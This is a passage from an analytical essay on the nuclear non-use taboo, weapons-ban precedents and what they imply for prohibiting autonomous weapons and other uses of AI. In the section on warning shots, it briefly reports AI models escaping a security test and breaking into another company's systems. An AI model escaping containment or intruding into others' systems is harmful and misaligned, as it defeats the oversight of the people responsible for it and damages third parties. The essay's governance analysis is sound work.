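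In the summer of 2024, Carpenter's laboratory also asked Americans about a nuclear attack on an Iranian city, and found that a majority opposed it. The two teams' figures are similar, but one team is alarmed that almost half of Americans would choose the strike, while the other is encouraged that more than half would not.

### From a questionnaire to a decision

A survey respondent decides alone, in a few minutes, with the researchers' guarantee that the nuclear strike will end the war and save the soldiers. No president gets that guarantee, as the Joint Chiefs recognised during the Korean War. Several studies reviewed by Goddard and Larkin found that support declines when researchers do tell people about the disadvantages of nuclear use.

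Sagan and Valentino argued that their experiment probably understated what people would accept in a real war, because no questionnaire can recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945. This is plausible for the public but less clear for leaders, who would feel the same anger and also have to answer for the result.

Survey experiments almost completely miss the strict kind of taboo, which works mainly by keeping an option from coming up, as when Powell told Cheney in 1991 that they should not even think about using nuclear weapons. In the Iran scenario, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs has already put the strike in a report to the president, so respondents learn that serious people consider it a normal thing to discuss. The experiment therefore measures whether individuals would still reject a nuclear strike after the institutions around them had stopped doing so, and many Americans would not.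 This weakens the claim that the public has absorbed a taboo, but it doesn't show how often a strike would reach the president as an option.

Public opinion affects the decision mostly through what leaders expect. Dulles held back in 1953 because he believed world opinion would not stand for an atomic bomb, and he had no survey experiment to tell him otherwise. If leaders came to believe the findings about Iran, that restraint could weaken without anybody changing their mind about nuclear weapons. (The researchers are plainly aware of the awkwardness; they present their results as a warning.)

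Reid Pauly got closer to decision-makers by studying the records of Cold War games in which members of the American elite chose whether to use nuclear weapons in simulated crises. According to Goddard and Larkin, he found that players worried about retaliation and about a reputation for "warmongering". This supports Paul's account of reputation and Tannenwald's account of people who obey a norm because others hold it. It is weaker evidence of a taboo in the strict sense, under which people would not consider a strike at all.

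War games have an advantage over questionnaires because the players had to defend their choices to colleagues, and an opponent could respond. But the players also knew it was a game, and career officials have good reason not to be remembered for wanting to use nuclear weapons. The Cold War players may also have feared disapproval that they would not face from today's public. Schwartz's respondents seem more willing to forgive a nuclear strike than the players expected anyone to be.

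### Threats, treaties and plans since 2022

Russia has openly put the norm under pressure. Within days of invading Ukraine in February 2022, Putin placed Russia's deterrent forces on a "special regime of combat duty". Responsible Statecraft reports that former president Dmitry Medvedev and other officials then made repeated threats, that Russia revised its doctrine to widen the circumstances for nuclear use, and that its strategic forces held additional exercises in May 2026, as the war on the ground went badly.

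The most dangerous moment came in the autumn of 2022, when Ukrainian troops had broken through near Kharkiv and were closing in on Kherson. Stallard (2026), in *The new nuclear terror*, describes how American intelligence picked up signs that Putin was considering a nuclear strike. American agencies put the chance of nuclear use as high as 50%. Bill Burns, the CIA director, flew to Ankara to warn his Russian counterpart, and Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, telephoned Sergei Shoigu, the Russian defence minister. Austin said that if Russia used a nuclear weapon, the United States would reconsider all the restraints it had been observing in Ukraine. Shoigu replied that he did not take kindly to being threatened.

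Russia gave up Kherson that November without using a nuclear weapon. Austin's warning may have deterred Putin, though it apparently included no explicit threat to reply in kind. Putin may also have seen little military use in a strike, or may never have been as close to ordering one as the CIA feared. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Russian leaders feel a taboo. It is better evidence that American leaders believed in the firebreak and thought a single small nuclear weapon, used on a country they had no treaty to defend, would change the war completely.

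New START, the arms treaty that expired on 5 February 2026, limited how many long-range nuclear weapons the United States and Russia could deploy, but not their use. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, dates the norm of non-use to the 1950s and 1960s. The first agreements to limit missile launchers came in the 1970s, and treaties that required deep cuts in deployed weapons came later. The norm therefore took hold before these limits existed, and it could presumably last without them.

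The treaties may still have supported the norm, because they obliged the two governments to keep discussing nuclear weapons as a special danger. Woolf thinks the whole order the treaties belonged to is under strain. In July 2026 she proposed that nuclear states begin by reissuing their old statements about the dangers of nuclear competition. Trump, Xi and Putin did more or less that in November, which required little of them and set no limits on nuclear weapons.

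The Pentagon has also been reviewing its nuclear strategy in 2026. Officials' public statements have been brief and general. In the 2026 National Defense Strategy, quoted in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026), the Pentagon promises to "modernize and adapt" American nuclear forces with attention to deterrence and "escalation management". Critics infer much more, and Cirincione (2026) warns in *Donald Trump Will Soon Have New Ways to Start a Nuclear War* that hardliners in and around the Pentagon are secretly drawing up plans that would greatly raise the risk of nuclear war.

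Outsiders can't check the plans if they are secret, and "escalation management" is vague enough to cover almost anything from better communications to limited nuclear strikes. But Cirincione's fear is reasonable in one respect, because if the review does give presidents more small nuclear options, they will be in roughly the same position as the respondents who saw a smaller strike beside a larger one.

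### Weakening, or only more visible?

People who think the norm is weakening can point to Russia's years of threats against Ukraine's backers, the end of the arms control treaties, and the large minorities of the public who would choose a nuclear strike if it saved enough soldiers. Schelling worried that governments weaken the tradition by advertising their readiness to break it, and Russia has advertised its readiness more loudly than any other government since the Cold War.

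The other reading is that people notice a norm mainly when somebody threatens to break it. Nuclear threats frighten people partly because nuclear use is still extraordinary, and the American reaction in 2022 showed that another government would try to punish a violator. In the summer of 2024, UMass Amherst's Human Security Lab found that 83% of Americans thought it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. Carpenter, who runs the lab, thinks the new era of threats has, if anything, strengthened the public's desire for nuclear norms. But her figures, quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, suggest that the norm has held steady rather than grown stronger, since the share who consider nuclear use a violation of international law has stayed at 83% since 2017.

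This second reading needs evidence that leaders face consequences for *threatening* to use nuclear weapons, and there is less evidence of that. The consequences Austin promised were for using one. Russia's threats had some of the effects it wanted, as Responsible Statecraft acknowledges, although Ukraine's backers kept sending it weapons. If nuclear threats work even a little, other governments will learn to make them. The fear these threats cause is also ambiguous evidence of the norm, because people would be afraid of a weapon this destructive whether or not they thought it was wrong to use it.

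The change since 2022 looks larger in what governments say and sign than in what the public believes. Americans' opposition to nuclear use was already conditional in 2015, and probably long before that, though nobody had run the experiment. Researchers have surveyed Americans repeatedly, and the British, French, Israelis and Indians at least once, but they have no comparison over time for Russia, where it would matter most because its leader came closest to nuclear use in recent years.

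### Copying a norm that bends

Public support for a ban can be conditional, which matters to anyone who uses polls to judge support for a similar norm on AI. In 2024, 83% of Americans in one survey said that a nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal, and 46% in another chose such a strike to save 20,000 soldiers in a hypothetical scenario involving Iran. If both figures held for the whole population, at least 29% of Americans (83 + 46 − 100) would want such strikes banned forever and would also choose one in the Iran scenario. Support for a ban on autonomous weapons could be as broad and as conditional. A campaigner would learn more by asking whether people would still want the ban if the enemy had such weapons and their own country's soldiers were dying.

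The nuclear norm also has two safeguards that a new norm would lack, and neither requires most voters to feel a taboo. Officials have had decades of practice in not proposing nuclear use, and some of the people who would have to carry out a nuclear order say they would refuse. An autonomous weapon removes some of the people who could refuse, and a commander who already uses it every day for permitted tasks could use it for a prohibited one without anyone having to propose it.

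The experiments suggest that training and procedure can produce some of the restraint that conviction doesn't, since soldiers who were reminded of the law before they faced the order were less willing to obey it. They also give a norm's defenders good reason to keep a milder version of a forbidden act off the list of options, even when it would do less harm, because some people who reject the act will support the milder version.

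## Can a prohibition form without one visible first use?

People who want a norm against some use of AI have no event like Hiroshima to build on. How much that matters depends on what Hiroshima did for the nuclear norm, and only some of its effects required a single event. Hiroshima showed people the horror of the weapon, helped to put it in a category of its own, gave the record of non-use a starting date, and showed what a repetition would look like.

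### What Hiroshima contributed

Most Americans approved of the bombing in 1945, and people came to regard it with today's horror over the next four decades. Schelling quoted an editorial by the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who compared the fortieth anniversary, with its huge demonstrations, to a major religious holiday and wondered whether the world was gradually sanctifying Hiroshima. Weinberg had always believed that the bomb saved lives, including Japanese lives.

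Still, seeing a weapon used does seem to help a prohibition form. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare many historical attempts to restrain weapons. They point out that governments foresaw what aerial bombing would do to civilians, but that nobody fully grasped the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until armies had used them. Foreseeing the harm of aerial bombing did little to protect cities from it.

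Hiroshima did not by itself settle which category of weapon the bomb belonged to, as the long argument over firebombing and poison gas shows. But the cause was undisputed, because President Truman announced within a day that a single atomic bomb had caused the destruction. A disaster whose cause remains in dispute can't help define a category in the same way, though a carefully worded treaty sometimes can help define one.

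A count of years without use needs only a starting date that people agree on, such as the day a treaty comes into force. The nuclear count starts from Nagasaki because it measures the time since the last use. It is harder to say whether a count can start again after a breach. Schelling asked whether, if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea, Richard Nixon in 1970 would have been as impressed by nineteen years of restraint as Johnson was in 1964.

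The ability to recognise a repeated use depends much more on the weapon than on the precedent of Hiroshima. A nuclear explosion would be conspicuous even if there had never been one before. A first AI disaster couldn't make later uses as easy to recognise, because an autonomous drone would still look like one with a human operator.

### What a clean record is worth when breaches are hard to see

In a hypothetical case, an observer thinks it equally likely that a rival always keeps a promise or that it cheats on 30% of the occasions when it could. After ten such occasions, the observer has detected no breach.

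If the observer detects every breach, a cheat could have come through clean only by happening not to cheat ten times running. The chance of that is 0.7 to the power of 10, or 2.8%. A rival that complies is certain to come through clean. Starting from even odds, the observer should now believe in compliance with probability

1 / (1 + 0.7¹⁰) = 1 / 1.028 ≈ 97%

Now suppose the observer detects only one breach in ten. The observer then catches a cheat on just 3% of occasions (0.3 × 0.1), and the cheat gets through all ten undetected with probability 0.97 to the power of 10, or about 74%. Belief in compliance comes to

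1 / (1 + 0.97¹⁰) = 1 / 1.737 ≈ 58%

The observer began at 50%, so ten occasions of apparent good behaviour have taught almost nothing.

| Share of breaches detected | Belief in compliance after 10 clean occasions | Clean occasions needed to reach 97% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97% | 10 |
| Half | 84% | 22 |
| One in ten | 58% | 115 |
| One in a hundred | 51% | about 1,160 |

Nuclear non-use is easy to verify. No state could have bombed a city with a nuclear weapon and kept it secret, so every war without such an attack counts fully as a case of non-use. A promise about software is probably much harder to verify, because engineers can change a program after inspectors leave, and the same machine can run with human approval one day and without it the next. The law professor Crootof (2015) argued in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that violations of a ban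 on autonomous weapons would be extremely difficult to identify, partly because autonomy is hidden and partly because nobody had agreed what the ban would cover.

Detection also affects whether a state has reason to keep the rule at all. In Schelling's account, as modelled earlier, a state refrains when *b* < *pV* + *s*. But a breach that nobody discovers neither ends the tradition nor brings punishment. If *d* is the chance of discovery, the condition becomes

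*b* < *d*(*pV* + *s*)

In the example of a tradition several decades old, the gain on the left-hand side was 10 and the right-hand side was 25. That state now refrains only if *d* is above 0.4. If others would discover one breach in ten, the right-hand side falls to 2.5 and the state cheats, even though the tradition is as old and valuable as before.

False alarms make cheating even harder to identify. Suppose that the observer catches one breach in ten, and that something suspicious also turns up on 5% of occasions when the rival has done nothing wrong. An honest rival then sets off an alarm 5% of the time, and a cheat about 8%. A single alarm lowers the observer's confidence that the rival is honest from 50% to 39%, which is weak grounds for sanctions. The accused government will say that its accusers misread the evidence, and will quite often be right.

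States have sometimes limited weapons without inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no provision for verification, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest this may be because governments assumed they could see one another's battleships under construction. They also cite a German bayonet of the First World War that had a saw edge for cutting wood. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed prisoners who carried one. No treaty banned the bayonet, and enemy troops could check for compliance whenever they captured a German soldier.

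Nobody can check software by looking at the outside of a machine, and states have good reasons not to let rivals look inside. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who say that the transparency that reassures a rival may also show it weaknesses to exploit. A rival that inspects a half-built battleship learns its size, which it would soon have learned anyway, but an enemy that inspects the program that chooses a weapon's targets might learn how to fool it. A government keeping its promise could therefore refuse inspection for the same reasons as one that is cheating, so outsiders can learn very little from a refusal.

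### Gas, lasers, submarines and mines

Other weapons show what can happen without a Hiroshima, and also what can happen with something close to one.

An early ban on poison gas did not prevent its use. Delegates at The Hague agreed in 1899 to forbid projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, before armies had them ready for mass use. The American delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that people had called every new weapon barbarous and then adopted it, as The National Interest's *AI Weapons Are Here to Stay* recounts. He was right about gas, at least for a while. The declaration did not mention canisters, which Germany used to release its early gas. The more durable norm came after gas had killed and maimed soldiers throughout the First World War.

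Several governments have broken the norm against gas since, including Iraq's in its war with Iran and Syria's in its civil war, but most others still observe it. Syria denied using gas and claimed no right to do so, which suggests that even a government violating the norm expected disgrace. This partly answers Schelling's question about whether a broken tradition can recover. Nobody can count the years of gas restraint the way Johnson counted nuclear ones, but the norm seems to survive without such a count.

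The prohibition on chemical weapons protects weak opponents badly. Scharre and Lamberth observe that Bashar al-Assad gassed Syrians without fear of retribution, and that Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War but never against a power that could retaliate in kind. Nuclear states have not used nuclear weapons against such weak opponents since 1945. Visibility may partly explain the difference, because a government can dispute for months what killed the people in a village, but nobody could do that after a nuclear strike.

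The National Interest offers a simpler explanation for the gas norm, which is that states gave up a bad weapon. Gas is hard to concentrate on a target, and the wind may blow it back. This explanation is partly right, but gas still has military uses, as Scharre and Lamberth point out. Even the threat of it makes enemy troops fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. American officers also did not rank weapons only by effectiveness. Schelling was confident that if Iraq had used chemical weapons with devastating effect in 1991, and the president had felt obliged to escalate, the armed forces would have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons over chemical ones, because they had trained with nuclear weapons and the profession despised poison. If he was right, the military considered chemical weapons less acceptable than nuclear weapons, even though they are less destructive.

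Blinding lasers had no first use in battle. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently by adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Twenty years later Crootof reported that no state had ever used one in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* describes how campaigners argued for the ban without any victims of the lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross showed people photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It also warned that the lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that manufacturers were about to export them in large numbers.

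The low price of the lasers gave strong armies a selfish reason to agree to a prohibition, as in the precedent argument. Experts at a Red Cross meeting in 1991 had estimated that rich countries would keep their monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most. After that, their own soldiers would face the lasers.

Human Rights Watch offered the ban on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Crootof disagreed, mainly because the laser ban had required armies to give up so little. They could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily, to aim weapons even if this happened to blind somebody, and to kill. Banning lasers that blind while allowing lasers that kill is morally bizarre, but it made the ban easy to comply with. Crootof seems right. The laser ban is good evidence that a prohibition can form without a first use, but it formed under about the easiest conditions possible.

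Submarines are the opposite case, in which the horror was visible and the rule collapsed anyway. In 1915 a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* without warning, killing about 1,200 people and causing enormous outrage. In the London Protocol of 1936, states agreed that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. But a submarine that surfaces to do this loses its concealment, which is most of its protection, and it has hardly any room for the crew. Both sides abandoned the rule in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

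Everybody could see these breaches, so poor detection can't explain the collapse. The rule let submarines do what they did best only in circumstances that hardly ever arose in war. Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban might have lasted longer than a rule about conduct. But a simple ban helps only if the states that want the weapon accept it, and when Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, other powers refused because submarines were a cheap way to counter a large fleet.

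The ban on anti-personnel mines formed without one defining explosion. Mines killed and maimed people one or two at a time, over decades and in many countries, often long after the war had ended. Campaigners used these casualties to argue for a ban, and in 1997 states agreed on a treaty. Its main rule is never to use the mines "under any circumstances", and Scharre and Lamberth note that the drafters put the complicated exceptions into the definitions, where they detracted less from that simple message. In 2008 states agreed on a similar ban on cluster munitions.

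Diffuse harm can stigmatise a weapon without a single major event, as it did with landmines. Mines are recognisable objects and survivors could say what had injured them, which helped the stigma form. It still took a very long time, and armies kept laying mines throughout.

The stigma against mines has turned out to depend on a country's neighbours. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania moved to leave the treaty. Russia, which borders each of them, had never joined and was laying mines in Ukraine. These governments had a use for mines again, and they chose to leave openly, through the treaty's withdrawal procedure. That is better than cheating in secret, because everybody knows what each country's position is. But their decision suggests that some governments disapproved of mines only while they did not need them, much as the people in the Iran experiments disapproved of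 nuclear strikes.

### Waiting for a Chernobyl

Some of the best-known people in AI expect governments to act only after a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, said in November 2026 that "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*, reports that he meant an attack on the energy supply that might bring down the financial system for a long time. Hinton thought that the world could recover from this and that leaders would take notice.

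In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls a bleaker version from the unnamed head of an AI company, who said that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case because it would get governments to regulate. Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that the alternative the executive had in mind was for governments to stay out and a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe to follow.

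These people are making a political forecast, not recommending a disaster. The histories of gas and the atomic bomb give the forecast some support, but the laser ban counts against it. Chernobyl is also a strange model for a prohibition, since the plant's undamaged reactors went on producing electricity, the last of them until 2000. The accident changed how governments thought about reactor safety, but most countries with nuclear power kept it.

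AI has already had what many people called a warning shot. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). People began arguing almost at once, and there were calls for OpenAI to disclose more (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Much of the AI industry worried that the government would respond by banning models that anyone can download. Many companies signed a letter against such a ban, and dozens formed an alliance to build open-source AI for cyber defence (Perrigo 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). In September Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry into OpenAI's "reckless" leadership (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI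 over Hugging Face breach*).

These reactions are understandable, and the damage was limited. But the reactions show that people can categorize the same event in several ways. They could blame one careless company, AI agents in general, or weak computer security, and the remedy for weak security might be more AI.

A larger disaster could leave the same confusion. Hinton allows that the blackout might come from AI acting alone or from people directing it. Investigators might need a year to find out which, and might still disagree. By then much of the public could have blamed hackers, an old power grid, or a foreign government. Some harms, such as a gradual rise in mistaken attacks across several wars, would not look like an event at all.

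Even a warning that everybody understood might not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, with nearly everything going to the winner. In the model, a disaster would hurt the winner and the loser alike, so that harm cancels out when a competitor compares winning with losing.

Suppose, for example, that winning the race is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and whoever wins, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would lower each side's payoff by 200. Winning is then worth 80 on average and losing −20, a difference of 100. If a warning shot convinces both sides that a disaster would lower their payoffs by 1,000, winning is worth 0 and losing −100. The difference is still 100, so both sides have the same reason to hurry even though they are much more frightened. If each side instead believes that its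 rival is more careless, so that the chance of disaster is 10% if it wins but 20% if its rival does, the warning raises the difference from 120 to 200 and speeds up the race.

This is a good reason to doubt that fear alone will make anyone stop, but it leaves out the choice to stop *together*. If each side has an even chance of winning, racing was worth 30 to each before the warning and is worth −50 after it. If a joint halt is worth 0 to both, the warning has made halting the better choice, as long as each can tell that the other has halted. Russell says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they would stop if everyone else did. A reliable way of checking on one another would help such companies more than another fright would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* does allow that a disaster could be severe enough to make governments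 change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for the harm.

Waiting for a disaster also assumes that the first one will be large enough to frighten governments but small enough to leave them working. Nothing guarantees that. The First World War and Hiroshima killed people on a terrible scale, but the world could still write rules afterwards, and even then the Geneva Protocol came seven years after the armistice. If people can't recover from the first unmistakable disaster, they won't be able to apply its lesson.

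*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out research questions about which events might serve as warnings, such as an AI slowly gathering resources or attempting something harmful and failing. Another question is how researchers could set up controlled scenarios that would convince people. Such a demonstration could do for AI roughly what the old photographs did for blinding lasers, although sceptics will point out, correctly, that the researchers staged it. Governments could also decide in advance which kinds of incident call for which response, so that they don't have to invent categories in the week after an incident such as a blackout.

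### Conditions for judging a prohibition

Crootof, combining her own research with a study by the legal scholar Sean Watts, lists twelve factors that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Scharre and Lamberth group their factors by whether states want a restriction and whether it could work, and they give military value the most weight. A shorter list is enough for judging a candidate prohibition on AI. Nuclear non-use would do well on most of that list but badly on how much states give up by complying, so a prohibition can succeed despite one poor answer.

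1. Can enemies state the forbidden act in a few words, and would they sort a new case the same way?
2. Would outsiders discover most breaches fairly soon, and could they prove who was responsible without demanding secrets that no government will hand over?
3. What does a party lose by obeying, and can it get most of the same advantage by permitted means?
4. Can the people who have to follow the rule do so under pressure, without exposing themselves to serious danger as a submarine crew did?
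5. Is there something for people to be horrified by, either in the practice itself or in a close relative of it, and does the horror attach to the whole category or only to its clumsier versions?
6. Will the states or companies that could actually build the thing join, and will they stay if a dangerous neighbour does not?
7. If somebody breaks the rule once, will the others be able and willing to restore it?

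## Autonomous weapons: a norm sought while the practice spreads

Armies had been using similar weapons for decades before anybody objected to autonomous weapons, so campaigners for a ban face a problem that opponents of the atomic bomb never had. A landmine nearly fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, since it needs no further human intervention once laid. So does a torpedo that homes in on the noise of a ship's propellers, which Germany was using by 1943. Since 1980 American warships have carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Hardly anyone minded, because people have so little time to respond to a missile. One that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds, and one flying three times as fast arrives in 17.

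Loitering munitions went a little further. These drones circle over an area until they find a target, then crash into it. Israel's Harpy, from around 1990, searches for enemy radars and can attack one that its operators didn't know was there. Newer drones use cameras and image recognition, so they can also look for vehicles or people. Each step was small, so an army that had accepted one had no obvious reason to refuse the next.

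The same kind of flight can also fall on either side of the line, depending on when the drone loses its radio link. A pilot might pick a tank before jamming cuts the link, leaving the software to finish the attack, or the link might fail first and the software might choose the target. To tell these cases apart afterwards, an investigator would need the drone's settings at launch and a record of its radio traffic, but the attack usually destroys the drone.

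### Libya and other candidates for a first use

The best-known possible use of autonomous weapons in combat took place in Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo there reported in March 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had driven back the army of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. They chased its retreating convoys with armed drones and with what the panel called "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

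The panel found that Kargu-2s were in Libya, in breach of the embargo, and described their capabilities. It named no one killed by a Kargu and did not show that any particular one had attacked without an operator's approval. Its wording, that the weapons had "remotely engaged" the convoys, could mean that somebody was steering them. Newspapers went further and reported the incident as perhaps the first time a robot had decided to kill somebody. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised an autonomous mode, but after the story broke, its chief executive said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed the button.

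The war in Ukraine has produced more candidates. Both sides jam each other's radio links, so both use drones that can lock on to a target and fly the last stretch alone. These drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here if a pilot picked the target. In October 2023 New Scientist reported, mostly on the developer's word, that a Ukrainian drone called the Saker Scout had attacked Russian forces on a small scale with no pilot involved.

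In Gaza the debate has been mostly about software that recommends targets to people. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army disputed this account. If the report is right, a person approved every strike and none of the weapons was autonomous, but the approval may have made very little difference to who died.

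In November 2026 it was still unclear how widely autonomous weapons were being used. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in combat in a few places but that no army has deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) lists Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where armies have used "AI-assisted" weapons, a much looser term that could cover a large share of modern drones.

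None of these cases became a marker, because in each one people dispute whether a person chose the target, which determines whether it was a first use. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate autonomy before a sale and play it down after a killing, while armies have little reason to say anything. The panel published its findings about a year after the Libyan convoys were destroyed. Even if someone proved that a Kargu had chosen its own victim, sceptics could still ask why that was the first use rather than a Harpy or torpedo strike long before.

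### Three places to draw the line

Governments have made some progress on describing the weapons they are debating. On 4 September 2026, a group of experts from the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

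The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls the text a significant diplomatic breakthrough but finds its description of these weapons hard to apply. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The new, looser wording might include it. The description is even harder to apply to a network in which any of several sensors might spot a target and any of several launchers might attack it, because nobody can say beforehand which combination is the weapon.

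A definition only establishes what governments are discussing. They also have to choose which uses to forbid. The table shows how the three main proposals would classify some cases.

| Case | Ban on all autonomous weapons | Ban on targeting people | Requirement of meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down a missile by itself | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if the crew supervises properly |
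| A drone finds and attacks a tank | Forbidden | Allowed, though there are people inside | Depends on the limits set before launch |
| A drone finds and attacks a soldier | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on the limits set before launch |
| An officer takes 20 seconds to approve a person whom software picked | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed |

A *full ban* would take away ship defences that navies have relied on for over forty years. Although it looks like the natural focal point, the equivalent of "no gas", its supporters would have to add exceptions at once, probably for defensive systems or for those aimed only at machines. Schelling gave "only for defenders" as an example of a rule that enemies would struggle to settle on, and it would be no easier to settle on for autonomous weapons, since an army can place a defensive system in territory it has just invaded.

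In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a *ban on targeting people* with autonomous weapons, along with a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough. The first ban needs no exception for missile defence, and it follows a distinction armies already know, since the 1997 mine treaty forbids mines that target people but allows those that target vehicles. It seems the best focal point of the three. It is still worse than the nuclear one, because a drone allowed to attack a truck has the same camera and explosive as one forbidden to attack the driver once he gets out. Armies would also give up a good deal by accepting the ban, because infantry on foot are among the targets they most want to hit in Ukraine.

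*Meaningful human control* is the most popular line and the least distinct. The British group Article 36 brought the phrase into use in 2013, and it spread partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what it meant. Control comes in degrees. An operator may have an hour or a few seconds to decide, and may see a video or only a dot on a map. The players in Schelling's games could not converge on differences of that kind.

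GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said states should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a system can carry out alone, and should be able to switch it off in time. These measures are sensible for an army that wants to keep control of its own weapons, but an enemy couldn't tell from outside whether anyone had followed them. The draft also left the investigation of suspicious incidents to each state's "internal mechanisms".

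The same draft barred states from using autonomous weapons that were inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of complying with the laws of war, but existing law already forbids this. The draft came close to the Red Cross's position in one place, where it said states "should" restrict the weapons to "military objects", but it did not require them to.

The version the experts adopted in September was weaker still, by most accounts. The Korean weekly 한겨레21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that phrases about human control and protection had been dropped. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, makes the milder charge that control was diluted. Earlier in the year, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the Belgian delegation had already warned the others not to get caught up in deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

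### Killer robots and human dignity

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its case for a ban, in 2012, and a coalition of groups launched the campaign Stop Killer Robots the following year. The name put missile batteries and drones that hunt people into a single category that nobody would want to defend, somewhat as "weapons of mass destruction" had done for nuclear weapons. In 2017 Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on dangers from AI, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones murder students. The film was fiction because the campaigners had no real attack comparable to Hiroshima to show.

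In an October 2026 survey, 94% of the Britons questioned favoured a treaty limiting AI weapons (reported in Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty. Even support this broad may be conditional, as support for the nuclear norm is.

The campaign has practical arguments, such as that machines will mistake civilians for soldiers and that nobody will be held responsible. Better engineering could weaken the first, just as precise bombs weaken the objection that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate. So some opponents prefer an argument that doesn't depend on errors, which Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, raised in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. The argument is that a person about to be killed should at least be at the mercy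 of somebody who understands what death is and could decide against it. A machine can't do either, so letting it choose treats the victim as an object to be processed. On this view, the killing is wrong even if the machine picks a lawful target and harms nobody else.

Critics reply that people in war have rarely been given that much consideration. An artillery crew shelling a wood doesn't think about the individuals in it, and a soldier killed by a shell has been treated with no more respect than one killed by an autonomous drone. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the crew's commander at least decided to shell that wood on that day. This is a real difference, but a small one if the drone's commander also chose where and when to attack.

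The dignity argument also has a drawback. If a machine would kill fewer bystanders than a frightened nineteen-year-old with a rifle, banning it would mean more bystanders die for a principle that protects somebody else. But the argument does support one of the proposed limits, the ban on targeting people. It gives a strong reason to forbid a drone from choosing a person to attack, and no reason to forbid a ship's gun from shooting down a missile, which has no dignity. Campaigners who rest their case on dignity would do better to ask for this ban than for the full one.

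### The case for the weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines could behave better than soldiers. A robot doesn't panic or take revenge for a dead friend. It can also wait to shoot until someone fires at it, because only a robot would be lost.

Whether this works depends a great deal on where the robot is. Suppose its software correctly recognises 95% of soldiers and mistakes 2% of civilians for soldiers. On a stretch of front with 990 soldiers and 10 civilians, it would mark about 940 soldiers and probably no civilians. In a town with 10 soldiers hiding among 990 civilians, it would mark 9 or 10 soldiers and about 20 civilians, so about two thirds of its targets would be civilians. The figures are invented, but even with much better software, a larger share of the targets would be civilians in the town than at the front, because civilians far outnumber soldiers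 there. This is a good reason to limit the areas where such weapons may be used and to distrust general claims that they are precise.

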